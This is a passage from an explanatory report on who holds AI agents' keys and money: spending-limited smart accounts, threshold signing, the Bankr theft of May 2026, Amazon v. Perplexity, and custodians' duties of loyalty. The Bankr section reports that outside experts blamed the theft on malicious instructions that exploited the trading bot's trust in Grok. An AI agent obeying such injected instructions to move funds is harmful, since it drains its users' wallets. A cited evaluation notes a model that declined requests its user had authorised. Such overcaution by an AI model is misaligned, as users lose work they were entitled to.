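Threshold signing restricts who can sign, but by itself it puts no limit on what they sign. A smart account limits the payments. It is a program on the blockchain that holds the money and contains the rules for spending it. On Ethereum and compatible chains, the usual standard is ERC-4337. With it, a payment by Ana's agent could go as follows:

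1. Ana uses the master key on her phone to sign a rule. The rule registers the agent's key and lets it pay a list of hotels and guides, up to €200 a day, for seven days.
2. The agent prepares a payment and signs it with its own key.
3. A bundler, a computer that collects such requests, submits it to a shared contract called EntryPoint. Anyone can run a bundler, so no single one can shut Ana out.
4. EntryPoint runs the validation code in Ana's account, which checks the signature, the expiry date, the recipient, and how much the key has already spent that day.
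5. If everything is in order, the account pays. Otherwise the chain rejects the request, whoever sent it.

Ana can cancel the agent's key by signing one more transaction, which takes effect when the chain includes it. As long as the travel company has no copy of the master key, it can't prevent this or raise the limits. Unlike a broker's rules, these limits therefore bind the custodian as well as the agent.

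Fortune's *Crypto wallets keep getting robbed due to a basic design flaw* (2026) argues for making this separation standard, so that the wallet carries only a spending limit, a list of destinations and a time window, while the savings stay in a vault. It reports that a 2025 upgrade to Ethereum made this possible for existing wallets such as MetaMask.

A thief who takes the key of Ana's agent as soon as it becomes valid can spend at most €200 a day for seven days, or €1,400. If Ana notices and cancels the key on the third day, she loses at most €600. With a 5% chance of theft, the expected loss from the limited key is at most €70. Keeping all €10,000 behind the 2-of-3 key would give an expected loss of €72.50, or about €271 with the shared supplier. The limited key therefore does about as well as a good threshold scheme, as long as nobody steals the master key.

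The €1,400 cap depends on how the code keeps count:

- If the allowance resets at midnight, a key valid from noon on Monday to noon on the next Monday covers parts of eight dates, and a thief can spend €1,600.
- If the limit counts only the stablecoin, the thief can take any other coins in the account.
- A blockchain account can also approve another address to withdraw coins later. If the limit ignores approvals, the thief can sign one for the full balance and collect it after the key has expired.

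The wallet rules in Circle's *Custom policies* cover both transfers and approvals for Circle's two stablecoins. Safe adds spending rules through modules, which are separate contracts that can move money without the owners' signatures. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* identifies modules as the main danger, because a badly configured one can give an agent the broad authority that the wallet was meant to withhold.

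Low limits can also block purchases that Ana wants. A €240 flight would exceed her daily allowance, so she would have to sign for it herself or raise the limit, and whoever can raise the limit has the real authority. In Binance's *Security settings*, an agent can look up its limits but only the owner's app can change them. Circle confirms each new address rule with a code sent by email. That would protect Ana poorly, because her agent reads her mail and could see the code.

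### Who can steal, block and recover?

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey from January 2026, covers four custody patterns: keys that users hold themselves, smart accounts, threshold custody, and signing inside isolated hardware. They differ in who can take the money, who can stop a payment, and who can recover the account.

| Pattern | Who can steal | Who can block a payment | Who can recover the account |
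|---|---|---|---|
| User-held key | Anyone who copies the key, including an agent that has it | Only the user, by not signing | Only a user who has a backup |
| Smart account | The agent up to its limits; the holder of the master key without limit; anyone who finds a flaw in the account's code | The principal, by cancelling the agent's key | The principal with the master key, or people the principal named beforehand |
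| Threshold custody | Any *t* share holders together, or one who can exploit a flaw in the signing software | Any *n* − *t* + 1 share holders together | Any *t* share holders, by moving the money to a new account |
| Hardware-isolated signing | Anyone who can change the program or its rules, or defeat the hardware | The operator, by switching off the machine | Whoever has a backup or the right to export the key, which may be nobody |

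A user who keeps the only key doesn't have to trust a custodian, but has to sign every payment personally. The other three patterns let an agent pay when the user is unavailable.

Commercial products often combine key splitting with enclaves. Privy, a wallet provider, sells app makers a kind of wallet that the survey describes as a threshold design. However, Privy's *User wallets* explains that Privy stores the key in shares and reassembles it in an enclave's memory to sign. The split therefore protects the key in storage, but signing depends entirely on the enclave. According to Privy's *Embedded wallets*, part of its older documentation, a user can also let an app make transactions from its own server, even when the user is offline. The app can then spend the user's money without ever learning the key. Under Privy's rules, whether users can take the key elsewhere depends on who owns the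 wallet and who has authorised the export.

### The Bankr theft of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, a stranger used Bankr's trading bot, Bankrbot, to empty a wallet tied to Grok. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot. It posted on 19 May that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and promised to repay all losses. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reproduces the post. Bankr also halted swaps, transfers and new tokens across its platform.

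Bankr's post did not disclose who held the keys to those wallets, and other descriptions conflict. Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025) calls them Privy server wallets, in which users handle no keys and Bankrbot can transact for them. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of Bankr's manual from June 2026, says that Privy signs subscription payments on the user's behalf. The developer documentation of the blockchain Base says on one page that Bankr stores and manages the keys, and on another calls the same wallet self-custodied. These sources support only that users did not normally handle the keys and that Bankr could cause the keys to be used.

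Outside experts do not agree on how the attacker got in either. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, attributed the theft to malicious instructions that exploited Bankrbot's trust in Grok, much as in the earlier case. SlowMist's incident record gives the same explanation. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026) instead lists the Bankr theft among that month's thefts through compromised keys. Austen Allred, one of the victims, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account.

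Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device, and check their computers for malware. That advice fits stolen keys better than a manipulated bot, because new keys don't protect against a bot that follows strangers' instructions. But a company that did not yet know the cause might well give the same advice.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. QuillAudits puts it at $170,000, while Bitcoinist reports that some users claimed losses of up to $150,000 from one wallet. SlowMist traced about $440,000 to three addresses linked to the attacker, though some of it may have come from elsewhere.

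Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default spending limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, a switch that pauses all payments, and an optional list of permitted recipients. The help page is undated. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *bankr* (2026), an outside security review, lists the same $500 defaults but dates from September, so it is unclear whether the limits existed at the time of the theft. If the daily limit had held for all 14 wallets, the attacker could have taken at most $7,000 in a day.

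Perhaps Bankr introduced the limits only afterwards, or the victims had raised theirs, or the limits did not cover every type of transaction. The attacker may also have signed with the keys directly, which would have bypassed any limit that existed only in Bankr's software. A limit in a smart account would have held even then, unless the stolen key was the master key. Nobody could undo the transfers, so the victims had to rely on the company's promise. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026), the Bankr agent told one user that confirmed transactions can't be reversed.

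### What if one vendor has several shares?

A key can be split into three shares and still be under one company's control. Suppose Ana's wallet needs two of its three shares to make a payment. One share is on the agent's server, one is with a policy service that checks each payment against her rules, and one is on her phone. If the travel company runs both the server and the policy service, it has two shares and can take all her money. Ana has only one, so she can't move the money away.

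Ana could instead keep two shares, one on her phone and one as a backup. The company could then neither rob her nor lock her out, but the agent couldn't pay for anything without her. If Ana has *a* of the *n* shares, she can act alone when *a* ≥ *t*, and the others can act without her when *n* − *a* ≥ *t*. Both are possible only when *n* ≥ 2*t*. The smallest split key that satisfies this is 2-of-4, with two shares for Ana, one for the agent and one for the policy service. But if each share independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least two rises from 0.725% to 1.4% with the fourth share. The agent's operator and the policy service can also still rob her if they collude.

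Separate companies can also depend on a common supplier. In August 2026 Privy learned of a breach at Metabase, which it used for analytics and customer support. Privy's *Post mortem on August 6th, 2026 Metabase security incident* (2026) says its wallet systems were unaffected because they run on separate hardware. A principal comparing co-signers should ask each one whether its wallet systems are separated in this way and where it got its signing software, because companies that look independent may have bought that software from the same supplier.

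### What if a co-signer refuses?

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes a dilemma about where to put the policy service. If its signature is compulsory, no payment can go through while it is offline, so an attacker who can't steal the money could still stop an urgent payment by knocking the service offline. Making the signature optional avoids this problem, but then the service's rules are only advice.

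The survey suggests 2-of-3 rather than 3-of-3 for this reason. If each signer is independently unavailable 5% of the time, a 2-of-3 wallet can't sign 0.725% of the time, by the same calculation as for theft. A 3-of-3 wallet can't sign 14.3% of the time. A court can also order a co-signer to stop signing, and a co-signer in a dispute over fees may stop answering.

A smart account can let a custodian refuse an agent's payments without letting it hold the principal's money. Ana's account can require two signatures for every payment the agent starts, one from the agent and one from the policy service, while her master key can replace either signer at any time. Ana could still lose the master key. She could protect it by splitting it between devices she controls, or by naming friends who can jointly replace it.

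### How much of this works outside blockchains?

Most of the services Ana uses accept only a whole credential, not shares of one. Her airline, for example, needs her full password at every login. A custodian can store the password in pieces, but some machine has to reassemble it to log in, as Privy's enclave reassembles a key. Splitting the password therefore protects it from theft in storage, but not from whoever controls that machine. The same is true of refresh tokens and API keys.

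Threshold signing works better where a service checks a signature, because the result looks like any other signature, so the service doesn't need to change anything. Fintoc, a payments company, requires a customer's software to sign every outgoing transfer in addition to sending an API key. Each signature covers the contents of the request, works only once, and is valid for a limited time. A business could divide that signing key between its own server and an independent approver, so a thief who broke into only one of them could not pay anyone. Few services that individuals use offer anything similar.

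Limits, expiry dates and cancellation carry over wherever someone other than the custodian enforces them, as a card issuer does with a capped card token. Meow's *Permissions, Toggles, and Caps* describes similar controls for business bank accounts. The customer sets a maximum for each AI agent, such as $10,000 for one and $50,000 for another, and can switch off wire transfers. Meow's own gateway rejects anything outside these settings before it reaches the partner bank. This restrains a hijacked agent but not Meow. If the bank enforced the customer's limits itself, they would restrain both.

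None of this works with the airline password, because the airline offers no more limited credential that Ana could give the agent. Many airlines sell tickets without a login, so the agent could often book new trips with a capped card token instead. It would still need her password to change a booking already in her account.

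## What does the law require of those who hold an agent's credentials?

Ana's airline may forbid her from letting an agent use her password. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled on such a ban, which Amazon had tried to impose on the AI company Perplexity.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before and after the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. The assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. Had it done so, Amazon could have blocked it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge issued an injunction that barred the assistant from Amazon, on the grounds that Amazon had not given permission, although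 the users had.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

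To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeals court considered only whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which depended on how Comet works:

1. The user's browser, running on her own computer, loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
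3. The servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

On the record in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that access means entering a computer system, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" does so, meaning a person. Perplexity's assistant, he wrote, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reading, the user had entered Amazon's system with the help of a tool, and Perplexity had not entered it.

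Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and it ran a promotion that sent messages within Facebook to its users' friends. The court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had agreed to the messages. Smith replied that the 2016 court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the difference was that Power's own systems sent messages on Facebook without going through a user's machine.

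The court also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so judges should read its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, people who shopped with the assistant could have been accomplices to a crime.

### What about agents that log in from the cloud?

The ruling is preliminary and concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win. The court did not decide what would happen if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant, or whether Amazon could bring other kinds of claim. It said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, illustrates the risk of breaching such terms with the case of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won its CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit, but later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction after a district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's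 user agreement.

The court did not consider a company that logs in from its own servers with its customers' stored credentials, so what follows is inference. Ana's travel company keeps her airline password in its cloud and sends it to the airline from there, without using her browser. Under the August 2026 reasoning, this company looks much more like the party that enters the airline's computers. Cooley likewise warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. The company could still argue that Ana acts through it, and a court might agree, because *Power Ventures* never examined that point.

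Access is an offence only if it is unauthorised, and that probably depends partly on the type of credential. Google issues refresh tokens to the travel company as a registered client, so Google has authorised the company to use them, at least until it cancels them. The airline issued its password to Ana and may never have heard of the company. If the company kept using the password after the airline told it to stop, it would be in roughly Power's position.

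The ruling gives custodians no direct reason to leave passwords with their users, because it depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The court did not need to settle the two companies' disagreement about credentials. Perplexity said that credentials stay on the user's device and never reach its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025), while Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and disclaimed responsibility for their security. A company could keep a copy of Ana's password, use her browser to log in, and still argue that only she had accessed the airline.

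The case continues, and Amazon now disputes the facts behind the ruling, alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 20 November the district judge suggested that a claim about Perplexity employees' conduct might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

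If the user is the one who accesses the site, the site may pursue the user. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He expects courts to look closely at what agent companies do for their users, and he describes an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the company becomes the actor. He recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, a software maker whose customers bought up scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, RMG passed some of those customers' requests through its own network addresses, which a cloud custodian does for every login.

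### Does a custodian owe its principal loyalty?

Amazon's lawsuit concerns what a service can demand of an agent company, and it gives Ana no claim against her own custodian. For that, she would look first to agency law, which governs people and companies that agree to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. Such a legal agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. It has to act for the principal's benefit in everything the relationship covers, so it can't take a secret commission or use the principal's property or confidential information for its own ends. The principal can agree to a particular conflict of interest once the legal agent has explained it.

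The duty can be breached even if nobody suffers a loss. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, give the example of a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information, which is a breach whether or not the client is harmed. If Unrollme had owed its users this duty, selling information from their receipts without their informed consent would have been a breach in itself. The FTC instead accused it of misleading people, because US consumer law mainly covers deceptive and unfair practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies were also about false marketing claims.

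They doubt that agency law, as it stands, covers AI agents. Software can't owe the duty, because the law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company that develops or deploys the agent probably doesn't owe it either, because agency requires the principal to control the legal agent's actions directly. They accept that a company that transacts for a user plays a similar role, but think imposing the duty would take a statute or regulation.

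Some custodians fit the category of legal agent better than others. The travel company takes Ana's instructions and buys tickets in her name, much as a human travel agent does, so she has a reasonable argument that it is her legal agent. A token vault that the company rents is a harder case, because it takes instructions from the company and has probably never dealt with Ana. If the vault is anyone's legal agent, it is the company's. The same applies to a model router.

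### What do the contracts promise?

Custodians can also use their terms of service to avoid such duties. In April 2026, Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents project. None of the providers accepted duties of loyalty. They did not expressly deny being legal agents, but achieved much the same effect by disclaiming accuracy, limiting liability and making users responsible for relying on the output. Paying for a better plan generally did not change this. OpenAI's business agreement goes further and states that the company and its customers are not each other's agents.

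These terms are for general assistants, so they are only indirect evidence about token vaults and wallet providers. They also don't settle the matter, because American courts consider how the parties actually deal with each other as well as the contract's label. Greenwood thinks this uncertainty is bad for providers too, since a court could later find a broader agency relationship than they expected.

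Software companies that serve law firms, by contrast, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm could lose the legal privilege that keeps its clients' communications secret. Greenwood takes this as evidence that consumer companies could choose different terms. The report proposes that agent companies promise specific conduct in their contracts, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it.

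The report tested whether an agent could keep such promises by giving GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a contract of this kind and 47 scenarios. A second model judged that it met the standard in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In some of the failures, the model was too cautious and declined requests its user had authorised. It passed every test of whether a conflict of interest influenced it, but there were only three. The experiment also covered only the agent's choices, and a company whose model was perfectly loyal could still copy the token database.

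### Two proposals for a statutory duty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with healthcare and finance. The duty would apply only while an agent acts for a user, and only to the tasks the user has delegated. They model this limit on federal pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

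Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which mainly aims to make large platforms admit their users' agents, overlaps with this proposal. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee that month, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The comparison below uses the June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

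| Subject | Stanford brief | June draft of the AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | The company discloses commercial ties and doesn't steer users to its partners against their interests | The agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment |
| User data | Other uses need informed consent | No advertising, profiling or sale, even with consent |
| Approval | Needed before certain high-stakes actions | The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations |
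| Records | Companies report harmful incidents to the FTC | The agent keeps real-time records that the user can request |
| Passing authority on | Not among the four duties | Needs the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation |

The last row would matter most for custody. Attackers took some of Hyperagent customers' GitHub tokens from Composio, a company those customers had not dealt with. Under the draft, an agent would need the user's specific authorisation to pass its authority to such a company, which would then owe the user the same duties. It is less clear whether merely storing a token counts as passing on authority, since the draft doesn't mention credentials in this context.

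The draft would leave much else uncovered. It covers agents that users authorise to deal with platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers, so it would probably cover an agent's access to Gmail but not to a smaller airline. Its term "custodial user agent" refers to the software that acts for the user, not to a business that keeps credentials. The custodian would write the records that its users may inspect, so a dishonest one could leave things out. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the draft doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that the technical and privacy conditions the draft depends on don't exist yet.

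### The case against a duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty costs money, partly because it rules out some sources of income. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push companies from advertising towards subscriptions, so some people would have to pay for a service they now get free. Companies would also have to insure against lawsuits of unpredictable size. Greenwood, who favours contractual loyalty, calls the fear of full exposure to agency law legitimate.

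Loyalty is also vague. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets one that is much more expensive than expected. It is hard to say whether that agent was disloyal, careless or merely literal. Vagueness is much less of a problem for custody itself. Whether a company used Ana's mail token for anything other than her trip is a question of fact, and a rule against such use doesn't require deciding what is good for her.

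It can also be unclear whose interests count. When a Vercel employee connected a work account to Context.ai, the employee signed up but the access belonged to Vercel, and the two might have wanted different things done with the data. A custodian with ten thousand principals can face conflicts between them, for example when two customers' agents want the last cheap seat to Lisbon. Lawyers deal with such conflicts by turning clients away, but a travel app can hardly do that at every booking. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies can balance conflicting duties, as healthcare and finance show.

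Enforcement is a more serious problem for custody. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users can't see most breaches and would usually have only small losses to sue over, so they don't want to rely on private lawsuits. The traditional remedy for disloyalty, returning the profit, is not enough either. In the earlier example, the company gains $20 and has a 1% chance of being discovered, so it expects to repay 20 cents.

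The draft would let the FTC treat each affected user as a separate violation, and the maximum civil penalty is more than $50,000 per violation. If copying gains a company $20 per user, a 1% chance of such a fine would strongly deter a large company. But a start-up with $5 million in assets and 10,000 customers can pay at most $500 per customer, so copying is still profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above 4%.

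### Bank-data aggregators, the nearest precedent

Plaid and similar companies, called data aggregators, held millions of people's bank logins long before AI agents existed. Many of these companies began by logging in as the customer and reading the web pages, as agents do now. The lawsuit over Plaid's conduct ended in the $58 million settlement, so no court decided what an aggregator owes the people whose logins it holds, and Plaid's promises to collect less data did not bind other aggregators.

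In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance in the United States, issued a general rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The rule would have made banks share customers' data for free with companies that the customers authorise. Those companies could have collected and used only the data reasonably needed for the requested service, and could not have sold it or used it for targeted advertising. Each authorisation would have lapsed after a year unless the customer renewed it, and aggregators working for other companies would have had to accept the same limits. The rule would also have barred banks from letting companies use a customer's own password to access the new data connections.

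Banks sued to stop the rule on the day the CFPB issued it. Under new leadership, the bureau first asked the court to strike the rule down, then decided in 2025 to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished the rewrite. The rule's first compliance date had not arrived, so its limits had not bound anyone. Until a replacement takes effect, access depends largely on private agreements, such as the one JPMorgan Chase and Plaid announced in September 2025, under which Plaid pays for the data.

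The rewriting also reopened the question of whether those who act for consumers must be loyal to them. The 2010 act gives data rights to consumers and to any "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for them. In August 2025 the CFPB asked the public whether "representative" should mean only someone with fiduciary duties. If so, a company would have to accept a duty of loyalty to get a customer's bank data. The AI AGENT Act similarly gives AI agents access to platforms in return for duties to users.

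### What happens to keys and funds if the custodian fails?

When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors share what it owns. They are not supposed to share property it merely holds for others, so a client's protection depends on whether the assets still legally belong to the client. Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency lender that filed for bankruptcy in New York in July 2022, had some customers whose assets were still legally theirs and others whose assets were not.

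Celsius's Earn accounts paid interest, and their terms transferred ownership of the deposited coins to the company. In January 2023 Judge Martin Glenn ruled that customers had accepted those terms by clicking to agree. About $4.2 billion in coins, held in some 600,000 accounts, therefore belonged to the bankrupt company. The customers became unsecured creditors and had to wait for a share of what was left.

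Celsius also had Custody accounts, which paid no interest and left ownership with the customer. A month earlier, Glenn had allowed customers to withdraw coins that had only ever been in Custody. Coins that customers had moved from Earn to Custody in the 90 days before the bankruptcy were a harder case, because US law lets a bankrupt company try to recover some transfers made in that period.

If a wallet provider holds Ana's €10,000 in stablecoin, its terms should state that the coins remain hers. It should also keep them apart from its own money and record which coins belong to whom. If it mixes its customers' coins together and some go missing, the customers may have to share the loss even if the terms are in their favour. A smart account avoids most of this risk, because a provider that failed would have only a limited key to the account.

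Ana's mail token and airline password are worth nothing to the bankrupt company's creditors, but its records of her travel may be worth something. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when the sale would break the company's privacy policy, though a judge can still approve it after appointing an ombudsman to consider customers' privacy. Whoever runs the company during the bankruptcy also controls the servers that store Ana's credentials, so she should revoke them as soon as she hears of the filing, without waiting for a notice.

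A court can order a bankrupt custodian to return a client's coins, but nobody can carry out the order if the company has lost the only key.
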